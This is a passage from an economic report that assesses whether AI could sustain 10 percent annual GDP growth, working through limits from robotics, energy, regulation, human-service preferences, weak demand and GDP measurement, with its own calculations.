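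A fixed supply of chips could also weaken the loop. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would have to wait for one another's experiments. The example with *r* above leaves this out, because it assumes that more efficient software increases every part of research equally.

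Evidence on science in general best fits the argument about bottlenecks. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (September 2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. If scientists work 40 hours a week and spend all the saved time on the same kind of research, research input rises by about 21 percent, and the stock of ideas is eventually 7 percent larger (own calculation). This gain is worthwhile but far below the 5.6-fold increase that 10 percent growth would initially require.

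The scientists may not be able to use all of that time well. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. If testing is a weak link, we would expect this result, because AI would produce hypotheses faster than laboratories could test them.

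These answers reflect how scientists use AI today. But a laboratory where AI also ran the experiments might not have the same bottleneck, and a growing backlog gives companies a reason to build one. If AI research is to sustain double-digit growth, the backlog should start to shrink as machines take over testing, well before the effect is visible in GDP.

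## Checking the limits outside the office

Even a laboratory where machines run every experiment needs equipment, electricity and, for a new drug, volunteers and a regulator's approval. The rest of the economy has similar requirements. Some would only delay growth. A factory that takes two years to build postpones its output, but a company can build ten at once. Others would cap the growth rate for as long as they lasted. A fixed number of builders would have this effect if no machine could do their work.

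Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to rapid growth. They assume that AI can do most or all of the tasks people do, and ask whether anything would still prevent world output from growing by 30 percent a year. They consider such growth about as likely as not this century. An objection could rule out 30 percent growth and still leave 10 percent possible. For example, they concede that growth would not be explosive if slow automation spread a ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years. Growth would still average 12 percent a year in that case (own calculation).

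### Robots for physical work

For most of history, a richer economy could feed more people, and more people came up with more ideas, which made the economy richer still. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) argues that this loop sped up growth for thousands of years but broke around 1880, when people began to have fewer children as they got richer. AI could restore the loop, because an economy can use its output to build more AI workers. Davidson concludes that growth above 30 percent by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

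Restoring the loop for physical work requires robots. About 61 million Americans work outside white-collar occupations (own calculation from the 2025 employment figures). Their work includes wiring houses, cooking, repairing cars and lifting patients, often in places not designed for machines.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes the most optimistic recent case. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that hardware is not the main obstacle. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human ones for over 50 years, and people have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. These machines lacked cheap, competent control, which AI is starting to supply. Robots can now fold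 laundry and assemble cardboard boxes.

The manipulators are weaker evidence than they seem. People used them in places they could not enter themselves, so speed and cost hardly mattered. A restaurant kitchen, by contrast, needs a robot that keeps up with orders and rarely breaks down.

Price looks like a smaller problem. Binder expects a humanoid robot to cost tens of thousands of dollars once factories make as many of them as cars. A $30,000 robot that replaced a $30-an-hour worker around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. If it worked at a quarter of the worker's pace and was out of service half the time, it would still pay for itself in 11 months, not counting power, repairs and supervision (own calculation).

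Production is growing fast from a low base. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives two estimates of worldwide humanoid shipments in the first half of 2026: 19,100, and more than 22,000, which would be almost 300 percent more than a year earlier. A Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments above 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total. AgiBot, the largest maker, had built 20,000 humanoids in total by September, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China's shipments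 in 2026 from 28,000 to 50,000.

For growth to stay at 10 percent with a σ of 0.3, machines would have to take over about 6.65 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In physical occupations, that is the work of about 4 million Americans in the first year. The United States alone would need 4 million new robots a year if each did one person's job, or 1.4 million if each worked three shifts. That is 27 to 80 times Morgan Stanley's forecast for China. If production doubled every year, it would reach that range between 2031 and 2033 (own calculations).

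So factories could probably make enough robots within a decade, but it is less clear that the robots would be useful. Manufacturers are still testing them on trial factory lines. According to *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026), the next test is whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify making so many. A robot that can't do a job adds to GDP only in the year a factory builds it.

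Until robots can do most physical work, the number of available workers will limit output. This seems to be the most serious limit on the list, and Erdil and Besiroglu count slow progress in robotics among the more compelling reasons why explosive growth might not occur. They still think it is unlikely to prevent such growth, partly because the last tasks to be automated add the most to output.

### How fast machines could build more machines

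Once robots can do every job in a factory, they can also build more robots, and the factories, mines and power plants that robots need. Binder's more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast such an economy could grow. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. A steel mill, for example, buys ore, coal and electricity. The series combines these purchases with data on the equipment each industry uses and how fast that equipment wears out. The result is the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together if they reinvested everything they produced.

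| What the calculation includes | Growth per year at today's operating hours | Growth per year with plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labor | 84% | 134% |
| Also the cost of robots and computing | 75% | 120% |
| Also more expensive mining and energy | 67% | 101% |
| Also time for construction and delivery | 57% | 80% |
| Also consumption by households | 26% | 38% |

Source: *The AI Industrial Explosion*; own conversion from continuous to annual rates.

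Robots make up 1.4 percent of this economy's output and data centers 0.5 percent. If both cost ten times as much, growth at today's operating hours would fall from 75 to 39 percent, which is still nearly four times the 10 percent needed for double-digit growth.

The present economy is a poor starting point, however. Machinery makes up 1.1 percent of US output but would make up 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates the transition, starting with a simple model in which investors build a fully automated sector alongside the existing economy. If *r* is that sector's own growth rate, *k* its capital in years of output and *i* the share of today's GDP that investors add each year, then:

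years until total output doubles = ln(1 + r × k ÷ i) ÷ r

With an *r* of 0.56 and a *k* of 3.5, output doubles in 5 years if investors initially put in 13 percent of GDP, in 9 years if they put in 1 percent, and in 14 years if they put in 0.1 percent. In the 1 percent case, the automated sector alone would push total growth past 10 percent in the seventh year (own calculations). The size of the initial investment matters much less than *r* because the sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

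These numbers describe physical output, such as tons of steel and numbers of machines. Binder does not convert them into GDP, because goods would become very cheap as machines made more of them. The calculation shows that, after full automation, the time factories need to build more factories would not keep growth below 10 percent. It can't show that fast growth is coming, because it assumes that robots can already do every job and that the country can make everything it needs.

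This would hold for a long time even if a few tasks still needed people. According to Binder, if people had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. At 10 percent growth a year, that would take 31 years (own calculation).

### Energy, materials and land

An economy that grows by 10 percent a year for 20 years ends up 6.7 times as large. If energy and materials per unit of GDP stayed the same, it would use 6.7 times as much of both. Greater efficiency and a shift toward services would reduce that increase.

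| Yearly fall in energy use per unit of GDP | Energy use after 20 years of 10% growth |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 times today's |
| 2% | 4.5 times |
| 4% | 3.0 times |
| 6% | 1.9 times |

*Own calculation.*

Energy use per unit of GDP in the United States has fallen by about 2 percent a year in recent decades, which is enough to keep total energy use flat with ordinary growth. If GDP grew by 10 percent a year, the same rate of decline would leave total energy use 4.5 times as high after 20 years. Keeping it flat would require energy use per unit of GDP to fall by 9 percent a year (own calculation).

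Even the 2 percent could be hard to maintain. It came partly from the growth of services, which use little energy per dollar of output, but rapid growth would require more construction and heavy industry. As calculated earlier, 10 percent growth would raise investment from about 25 to 53 percent of GDP unless capital became more productive. In an economy 6.7 times as large, investment would be 14 times as large (own calculation). Most steel and cement is used for investment, so demand for them could rise faster than GDP. AI also uses a lot of electricity. According to an IMF article (2025), supplies of electricity and chips will determine how fast AI advances.

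The Earth has room for this much energy use. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that it receives 44,000 trillion watts of sunlight and that humans use 40 trillion watts, or about 0.1 percent as much. Elsewhere in the paper they give the share as 0.01 percent. The two shares conflict, so this report uses the larger, more cautious one. If energy use per unit of output stayed the same, a world economy 6.7 times as large would use energy equal to 0.6 percent of that sunlight (own calculation).

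It is harder to say how fast the economy can build power plants. Without efficiency gains, energy supply would have to double every 7.3 years to keep up with 10 percent growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that energy is the slowest of the essential industries to expand, because it is already large and needs a lot of capital for each unit of output. After full automation, energy supply would take about four or five years to double, allowing for construction time and reasonable rates of saving. In a more cautious case, with 30 percent of GDP saved and a year's lag before new capital starts work, it would take just under seven years. That is barely fast enough, though better efficiency would leave some margin.

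If AI automated only office work, people would still have to build all the power plants and transmission lines. If office workers retrained and spread evenly across the remaining occupations, the number of builders and electricians could grow by at most 2.7 times. Energy supply could well hold economic growth below 10 percent.

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, Clancy suggests that some industries may run short of raw materials such as rare earth metals. Besiroglu replies that a resource can limit growth only if it is vital, it has no substitute even with advanced technology, and no effort could increase its supply about tenfold.

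Most metals seem unlikely to limit growth much. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that as the economy doubled several times, mining copper, nickel, lead and zinc would take two to three times as much capital per ton, and iron about 1.5 times. This would barely affect growth because mining is a small part of the economy. Even if all mining, including oil and gas, took 20 times as much capital, a fully automated economy could still grow by 18 percent a year if it reinvested everything it produced, though with normal consumption growth would probably fall to about 9 percent (own calculations).

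Oil is the main exception. People have already extracted about half of the recoverable oil, and building the capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. A world economy growing at 10 percent a year would reach that size in less than 15 years (own calculation). It could switch to electricity but would then grow more slowly. With plants running around the clock, a fully automated economy that reinvested everything would grow by 65 percent a year on nuclear power or 57 percent on solar power, compared with 120 percent on fossil fuels. The solar figure assumes four hours of battery storage. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a reader called this far too little for reliable power, and the author agreed. Even if more storage cut the solar rate by half, growth would stay above 10 percent.

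Land is not scarce overall. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. An economy 6.7 times as large would need about 10 million square kilometers if it used as much land per unit of output as today's (own calculation). But the supply of land in a particular place, such as central London, is fixed. Scarce sites would get more expensive and take a growing share of income, but this would probably slow growth only gradually.

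During the first 20 years of a fully automated economy, limits on energy and materials would mostly delay 10 percent growth rather than prevent it. Some of these limits would later cap growth, because no economy can keep doubling its use of energy or land forever.

### Construction and clinical trials

Large factories usually take one or two years to build. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, and crews of robots working day and night might make that speed normal. Even at current building speeds, construction time would not prevent 10 percent growth. Money spent on a two-year project produces nothing for about a year on average. In an economy growing 10 percent a year, companies would therefore have to invest about a year ahead, which would raise the required investment from 53 to 58 percent of GDP (own calculation).

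Clinical trials are harder to shorten, because researchers have to wait to see what happens to patients. For example, Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. The company gave it to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the last stage before approval, on September 9, 2026, according to its announcement *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (September 2026). The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well. An economy growing at 10 percent a year would expand by a third to a half in that time.

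The time a clinical trial takes delays each drug, but many trials can run at once. If AI let companies start ten times as many trials each year, then about four years later ten times as many would finish each year. Companies would need enough patients, and enough doctors or machines to treat them. For rare diseases, patients could run short.

Waiting becomes a cap when each step depends on the result of the one before. If researchers have to see how one treatment works before they can design a better one, then:

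yearly improvement = (1 + gain per round)^(1 ÷ years per round) − 1

If each round of research takes four years and improves treatment by 20 percent, treatment improves by 4.7 percent a year, however many researchers work on it. Improving it by 10 percent a year would require either shorter rounds or a 46 percent gain in every four-year round (own calculations).

Besiroglu expects AI to shorten the wait in several ways. Researchers could test many designs at once, plan more informative experiments, and replace some tests with simulations. An aerospace company could launch dozens of different rockets at once instead of waiting for each one to fail before designing the next. This would waste money, but a much richer economy could afford it. Clancy considers these answers speculative, and they seem to suit rockets and computer chips better than medicine. Engineers understand rocket physics well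 enough to simulate much of it, but nobody can yet simulate how a new drug will affect a patient over several years.

Some products also take a fixed amount of time to make or use. Crops need a season to grow, and people have only so many hours a day to watch films. A reviewer of Davidson's report made a similar point about travel. Self-driving cars remove the need for a driver, but ten times as many cars would not get anyone across town faster, and could make traffic worse. Faster trips would require new kinds of vehicles and infrastructure for them.

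The economy could still grow quickly at first, but these sectors are weak links, so they would gradually lower the average growth rate.

### Permission

Regulations may prevent a machine from doing a job it is capable of doing. Clancy's examples include licenses for doctors, lawyers, accountants, plumbers and cosmetologists, planning permission and environmental reviews for buildings, and approval for drugs and autonomous aircraft. Changing these rules takes time in a democracy, and people who would lose their jobs or investments have good reason to oppose it. A company that is liable for an AI's mistakes may also keep a person to check the work, even where the law doesn't require one.

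A good safety record may not be enough to keep driverless cars on freeways. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Yet in Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

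Both the ban and the crash record are understandable, because the record covers how often Waymo's cars are in crashes that hurt people, while California acted on a kind of mistake that few human drivers would make. A software fault can also affect every car at once. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

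The ban was narrow, though, and a week later Waymo's cars were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. Restrictions like this slow the spread of a technology without stopping it, and new evidence or better software can end them.

Binder argues that broader restrictions could not last, because if one US state banned robots, companies would build in the next one, and a country that allowed robots would be much richer within a few years. But Waymo's nationwide pause after a ban in one state suggests that restrictions can spread too. Competition between places also works better for factories, which can move to another state, than for services like nursing, which must be provided where the patients are.

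Erdil and Besiroglu point out that Britain once banned skilled workers from emigrating and companies from exporting machinery. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers often got both out anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans as futile. They expect control of AI to be about as leaky as control of nuclear weapons. The British bans are an imperfect comparison because they tried to keep technology from foreigners who wanted it, while Clancy's examples restrict technology at home, where the government can inspect the building site or the clinic. Besiroglu acknowledges that regulation has arguably slowed nuclear power.

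Regulation therefore seems more likely to delay growth than to cap it, except where the law reserves work for people indefinitely. How much those laws would limit growth depends on how much work they cover. Customers may also want some work to be done by people.

### Preference for human service

People pay to watch human chess players even though computers play better. Many would also want a human teacher, therapist or judge. The Foundation for American Innovation points to baristas in Washington, DC, who earned $17.47 an hour in 2023, before tips and benefits, while the average wage in India was $2 to $3. Machines can already pour coffee, but customers in a rich city can afford to have a person do it, and better robots would not end this demand.

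Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the effect by applying the earlier formula for the ceiling on white-collar automation to the share of tasks people keep. In their most pessimistic case, with a quarter of tasks reserved for people and a σ of one third, output still rises eightfold, enough for about 28 years of 10 percent growth (own calculation). They consider a share of 5 to 10 percent more realistic. But their calculation assumes that robots do all the other tasks. The table below shows how much this assumption matters if law or preference reserves a quarter of office work for people.

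| Who does the work | Share of today's human tasks left for people | Years of 10% growth, σ = 0.3 | Years of 10% growth, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all office work, no robots | 38% | 19 | 26 |
| People keep a quarter of office work, no robots | 53% | 12 | 17 |
| The same, but robots do half of physical work | 34% | 20 | 28 |
| The same, but robots do all physical work | 16% | 35 | 49 |

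*Own calculation. All figures are upper limits, because they assume that machine labor is free and that workers and capital adjust fully.*

At a σ of 0.3, the economy could grow 10 percent a year for 20 years unless people kept more than about 35 percent of today's tasks. Preference alone probably won't keep that much work for people, but preference, regulation and slow progress in robotics together easily could.

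The formula may also understate the effect of preference, because it assumes people want the same mix of human and machine services as they get richer. Someone whose house, car and food cost almost nothing might spend most of their income on private teachers, live music and personal care. GDP growth would then depend mostly on how much better people got at those jobs. As Erdil and Besiroglu point out, the production of energy, chips or weapons could still grow explosively.

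### How the limits combine

The verdicts in the table below are for 30 percent annual growth and assume that AI can do most or all human tasks. The last column applies the objections to 10 percent growth, without assuming that robots are ready.

| Objection | Erdil and Besiroglu: will it block 30% growth? | Likely effect on 10% growth (own assessment) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds back AI | Unlikely | Delay, or a cap if it reserves a large share of work for people |
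| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Mostly delay for 20 years after full automation, possibly a cap before it |
| Automation is slow | Unlikely | Cap for as long as people do most physical work |
| People can't trust AI to work alone | Unlikely | Cap if much of the work needs supervision |
| Research is harder than expected | Very unlikely | Lower growth from ideas, less effect on growth from robots |
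| Statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Lower measured growth only |
| People prefer human service | Very unlikely | Cap, probably after 20 years if robots do the physical work |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely | A reason for doubt, but not a limit |
| Physical laws limit production | Very unlikely | Cap in the distant future |

Nine objections that are each unlikely to block explosive growth can still be likely to block it together. If "unlikely" means a 20 percent chance, "very unlikely" means 5 percent, and the objections are independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth is only 27 percent (own calculation). Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at about 50 percent, partly because they expect the objections to be correlated. AI good enough to solve one bottleneck would probably help with the others, and several of the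 objections matter only if σ is low.

That is reasonable for bottlenecks that research can solve, such as clumsy robots or expensive batteries. It is less convincing for regulation and for people's wish to have a human in some roles, such as conducting a wedding. A more capable AI might frighten voters into stricter rules, and it would not remove that wish.

In the debate, explosive growth means at least ten times the past century's growth rate for a decade. Clancy thinks no single limit would prevent it, but the limits together probably would, because each industry has its own. Some need a scarce material, others need data that nobody has collected, and others wait for permits. As companies overcome these problems in some industries, those industries' products get cheaper and count for less in GDP, while the slowest industries count for more. Clancy therefore gives explosive growth a 10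 to 20 percent chance even if AI can do most or all human tasks, while Besiroglu gives it 65 percent.

They disagree less about 10 percent growth. Clancy thinks it very likely that AI will speed up growth, and he is most doubtful about rates of 20 percent and above. But both assume AI can do nearly everything people do, including physical work. If AI could do only office work, there would be more of the bottlenecks Clancy describes, and AI would have fewer ways around them.

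## Allowing for lost wages, spending and what GDP counts

The limits discussed so far all concern how much an economy can produce. Measured growth could also fall short because laid-off workers might be unable to buy the extra output, or because GDP might count only part of what AI provides.

### The case for a collapse in spending

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, published in February 2026 by the investment research firm Citrini Research, is written as a memo from June 2028. In it, AI brings companies record profits until mass layoffs of white-collar workers sharply reduce consumer spending. Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 falls by 38 percent (Lichtenberg, 2026). Citrini uses "ghost GDP" to mean output that AI adds to the national accounts while consumers get poorer (Fortune, 2026). The firm called the memo "a scenario, not a prediction", but it may have contributed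 to an 800-point fall in the Dow the day after publication.

That last suggestion comes from the economist Paul Krugman, who rejects the argument itself. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, he accepts that people hurt by AI will spend less, but argues that if AI makes companies more productive, prices fall and everyone else can afford more. He thinks a recession would follow only if the losers had so much debt that they cut spending by more than the winners increased it, and he finds no evidence for that. In *Good Things Are Good*, Barro takes one of Citrini's examples, in which competition wipes out a delivery app's profit margin, and argues that the savings go to diners, drivers and restaurant owners, who can spend them.

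These replies are right that the income doesn't vanish, because whatever buyers pay for a product becomes someone's income. But they are less informative about a case where most of the income goes to people who spend little of it.

Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, works out that case with a simple formula:

output = spending that doesn't depend on income ÷ (1 − fraction of extra income that people spend)

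In his example, workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and capital owners spend 20 cents. With a labor share of 60 percent, average spending is 62 cents per extra dollar. If spending that doesn't depend on income is 38, output is 38 divided by the unspent share, 0.38, or 100. If AI cuts the labor share to 5 percent, average spending falls to 23.5 cents, and output falls to 52 even if lower prices raise the spending that doesn't depend on income to 40. With that same 40 and the 45 percent labor share of the extreme scenario for 2030, output would be 82 (own calculation).

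Output falls this far because the formula leaves out investment. In the formula, the money that owners save buys no machines, and nobody borrows it. Imas concludes that AI probably won't shrink the economy, though weak demand could push growth toward the low end of forecasts.

### A recession or a lasting limit

Central banks and governments can respond to weak spending. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) models automation that raises the capital share from 40 to 43 percent and the output the economy could produce by 10 percent. If the central bank holds the real interest rate fixed, actual output falls by 7 percent (own calculation from the paper's formula). If it instead sets rates to keep everyone employed, the same automation causes a boom, driven at first by investment. Workers' consumption falls before it eventually rises above its old level.

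The central bank faces two difficulties. Early on, real wages have to fall for displaced workers to find jobs, and since employers rarely cut pay in dollars, prices have to rise. Once the investment boom is over, the interest rate needed for full employment may fall below zero. The simulation probably exaggerates the second difficulty, because its real return on safe bonds starts at only 0.5 percent and can't go below zero, whereas a central bank with 2 percent inflation can push the real rate to about −2 percent. Governments can also cut taxes or send people money.

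A recession therefore seems a serious risk if layoffs come as fast as in the extreme scenario, where unemployment reaches 12 percent. But a recession lowers the level of output, and growth is faster than usual during the recovery. Weak spending could hold growth at 2 percent in an economy capable of 10 percent only if it fell further behind capacity every year. After ten years, more than half of that capacity would be idle (own calculation). Firms would stop adding capacity long before then, so weak spending could limit growth permanently only by discouraging investment.

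In Imas's version with investment, capital is worth three years of output, and investment is 15 percent of output before AI. After the labor share falls to 5 percent, investment would have to exceed 50 percent of output to use all the savings. He calls this unrealistic unless many more profitable investments appear. But with 5 percent depreciation, an economy with that much capital would need to invest 52 percent of output to grow by about 12 percent a year (own calculation). If the economy were building power plants and robot factories, the savings could therefore fund double-digit growth instead of causing a slump.

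In an interview with Imas and Philip Trammell, the podcaster Patel said it would be crazy for people to have human-level AI and not want to invest in more data centers. Building machines that build other machines doesn't require wage earners as customers. Owners might also spend more than Imas's example assumes. Trammell imagines a medieval Mongolian who predicts that rich people will have all the yogurt, yurts and horses they want and spend the rest of their money on singers. That prediction would have been wrong, because people invented new things to buy.

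All this depends on having enough projects worth investing in. If AI automates only office work, investment will fall once firms have adopted AI and built the data centers they need, but much of the income will still go to owners. Weak spending is most likely to last then, when growth would be slowing anyway.

A different objection is that firms automate too much because each ignores the sales other firms lose when it replaces workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry of *N* identical firms. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole cost saving but bears only 1/*N* of the lost spending. In their example, AI costs 30 percent of the wage, displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income, and workers spend half of their income on the industry's products. With many firms, the industry automates twice as many tasks as would maximize its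 combined profits. But the basic model fixes each firm's output, so the lost spending reduces prices and profits without reducing real output. The result explains why firms might regret automating, but it doesn't show that real GDP would stop growing.

### What transfers and shared ownership would do to saving

Transfers from owners to workers help in a slump because workers spend more of the money than owners would. At full employment, that extra spending leaves less for investment. Restoring white-collar incomes in the extreme scenario would take about 9 percent of GDP. With Imas's spending rates, transferring that much would shift 6.3 percent of GDP from saving to consumption. If capital is worth 3.5 years of output, the capital stock would grow about 1.8 percentage points a year more slowly (own calculation).

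| Proposal | Likely effect on saving at full employment |
|---|---|
| Universal basic income or negative income tax | Lower |
| Subsidies for employing people | Lower |
| Public investment fund that pays dividends | Lower, depending on how much it pays out |
| Capital stakes that people can't sell | Lower if they spend the income, little change if they reinvest it |
| Consumption tax used to buy shares for everyone | Higher at first, lower once people spend the returns |
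| Tax on automation | Less income shifts to owners, so lower |

*Own assessment.*

A negative income tax guarantees everyone a minimum income and takes back part of it as they earn more. Imas told Patel that it would protect people from the day it became law, while capital stakes take years to pay off. But he worries that people who live on government checks would depend on whoever is in power. Owning capital would give them property rights instead. It is hard to choose what to own, though, because today's leading AI company might fail while an unknown robotics firm takes over.

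Imas prefers a sovereign wealth fund that pays dividends to all citizens, like Alaska's Permanent Fund. If such a fund received the same 9 percent of GDP but paid out only half, it would reduce the growth of capital by about 0.6 percentage points, a third of the reduction from cash transfers (own calculation). He would also prevent people from selling their stakes, so that people without wages would still have capital income.

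Fornaro and Wolf favor employment subsidies or lower taxes on labor, which make hiring cheaper and raise workers' incomes. They find that a subsidy crowds out investment at full employment but encourages it in a slump, when firms need more customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that only a tax on automation can correct the incentive they describe. In their example, the tax would take half of what a firm saves on each task, and firms would automate half as much. Double-digit growth requires automation to run well above its past pace, so this tax would make that growth harder to reach.

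Too little saving could also hurt growth. Imas describes *Robots Are Us*, a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which young workers' savings pay for the economy's capital. When software replaces the people who write it, wages fall and the young save less. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its starting level because the capital stock has shrunk by 65 percent. If people save much more of their wages, they end up permanently better off. Each period in the model lasts 30 to 40 years, so governments would have time to respond. But a government that had ended a slump by giving people more to spend might later have to encourage saving.

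### Why cheap output counts for little

Even if people buy everything AI produces, it may add little to real GDP. Real GDP growth is roughly the average growth in output across all products, weighted by each product's share of spending. If a product's price falls faster than its output grows, its share shrinks, and further increases in its output add less to GDP growth. This has happened to computers, which still account for only a few percent of US income despite becoming vastly more powerful. Trammell describes Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, as a halving of the value of computation every 18 months.

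Suppose people in an economy spend $5 of every $100 on AI services and $95 on everything else. Over the next year, AI output doubles and its price falls by 49 percent, while other output grows by 2 percent at unchanged prices. Total spending is now $102, and AI's share is still 5 percent. There are two ways to measure the growth:

- **At last year's prices**, output rises from $100 to 2 × 5 + 1.02 × 95 = $106.90, or 6.9 percent.
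- **At this year's prices**, last year's output would have cost 0.51 × 5 + 95 = $97.55, so the rise to $102 is 4.6 percent.

US statisticians take the geometric average of the two, called a Fisher index, which gives GDP growth of 5.7 percent. If this continued for ten years, AI output would be 1,024 times as large, but GDP would be only 1.7 times as large.

| AI's share of spending | GDP growth in year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
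|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks (σ = 0.5) | 5.1% | 2.8% | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| Stays at 5% (σ = 1) | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Grows (σ = 2) | 6.2% | 9.9% | 16% | 49% |

*Own calculation. AI output doubles every year, other output grows by 2 percent, and AI starts at 5 percent of spending.*

If AI's share of spending stayed constant, it would have to be about 11 percent for GDP to grow by 10 percent (own calculation). The low growth in the first row reflects the weak-links problem, not a statistical error. The problem shows up in prices because people will pay very little for more of something they already have in abundance.

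Some evidence suggests AI could be different. Patel points out that renting an H100, an AI chip from Nvidia, costs more than it did three years ago, even though much better chips are now available. Better models have made computing more valuable. If that continues, AI's share of spending could grow, and its output would count for more in GDP.

### Adjusting AI output for quality

To measure growth in AI output, statisticians have to decide how much AI has improved each year. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on AI computing rose from $37 billion in 2023 to $219 billion in 2025, about 144 percent a year. The amount of computing grew faster, by 213 percent a year, because chips also improved. After a further adjustment for better models and algorithms, they estimate that AI output grew by almost 2,300 percent a year.

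Most of the adjustment comes from the price of using models. Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model at each level of benchmark performance and find that the price per token, roughly a word fragment, fell by 97 percent a year. After allowing for longer answers, they estimate that the price of AI output fell by 94 percent a year. For training, they use an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two thirds a year. Data on how companies divide their computing between training and using models are scarce, so they assume an equal split.

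They calculate that this improvement would have added 2 percentage points to US growth in 2024 and 4 points in 2025 if all of it had passed directly into final goods and services. They call these figures upper bounds. The result depends heavily on which year's prices are used. AI's output in 2025 would add about 7 points to growth at 2024 prices but only 0.7 points at 2025 prices, and the Fisher index gives the 4 points in between (own calculation from their figures).

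The 4 points also depend on the price index. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) reports that an OECD index of AI prices, also adjusted for quality, fell by about 80 percent between March 2023 and January 2025. That is a fall of 58 percent a year, and applying that rate to all AI output would reduce the 4 points to about 1 (own calculation).

The true effect on GDP was probably smaller still. A model that scores twice as well on a benchmark is not necessarily twice as useful, and many people use powerful models for simple tasks. Businesses also buy much of AI's output to make other goods and services. When a law firm uses AI, GDP counts the legal advice that households buy, so better AI raises GDP only if the firm gives more or better advice, or frees up workers for other jobs. Korinek and McKelvey worry that the error in official growth figures could become much larger once AI replaces workers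 on a wide scale instead of helping them. They don't claim that the figures are far off today.

### Free help at home

GDP mostly measures market transactions, as Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) notes, so it misses most of the free help people get from AI. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) finds that American households use ChatGPT mainly for productive but unpaid tasks, such as education and job search. People who adopt it spend as much time as before on productive online activities and more on digital leisure. The paper infers that AI makes the productive tasks more efficient. The extra leisure makes people better off, but GDP doesn't count that benefit.

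AI can lower GDP while making people better off. Someone who used to pay an accountant $300 for a tax return might now do it with a free chatbot. GDP then falls by $300 unless the person spends the money on something else. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* warns that the same could happen on a large scale. The statistics capture what people spend on AI, but they capture what it produces only when someone sells the result at a visible price. This "dark output" would make the economy look weaker than it is, the opposite of the effect of Citrini's "ghost GDP".

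The benefits that GDP misses are probably modest so far. If 150 million Americans each saved two hours a week at home, worth $20 an hour, the total would be about $310 billion a year, or 1 percent of GDP (own calculation), and that gain would happen only once. For actual growth to be 10 percent when measured growth is 2 percent, uncounted benefits would have to increase by about 8 percent of GDP every year.

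*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) says that some economists have proposed GDP-B, a broader measure that includes the value of new and free goods. AI's contribution could be considerably larger by that measure. A free tutor and doctor in every home could transform people's lives without bringing double-digit GDP growth, so anyone who predicts 10 percent growth should say whether they mean GDP or a broader measure.

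## Comparing forecasts with the economic record

Most published forecasts are for GDP, but many omit the years they cover or leave it unclear whether the number is a yearly rate or a total gain.

### Predictions from AI companies

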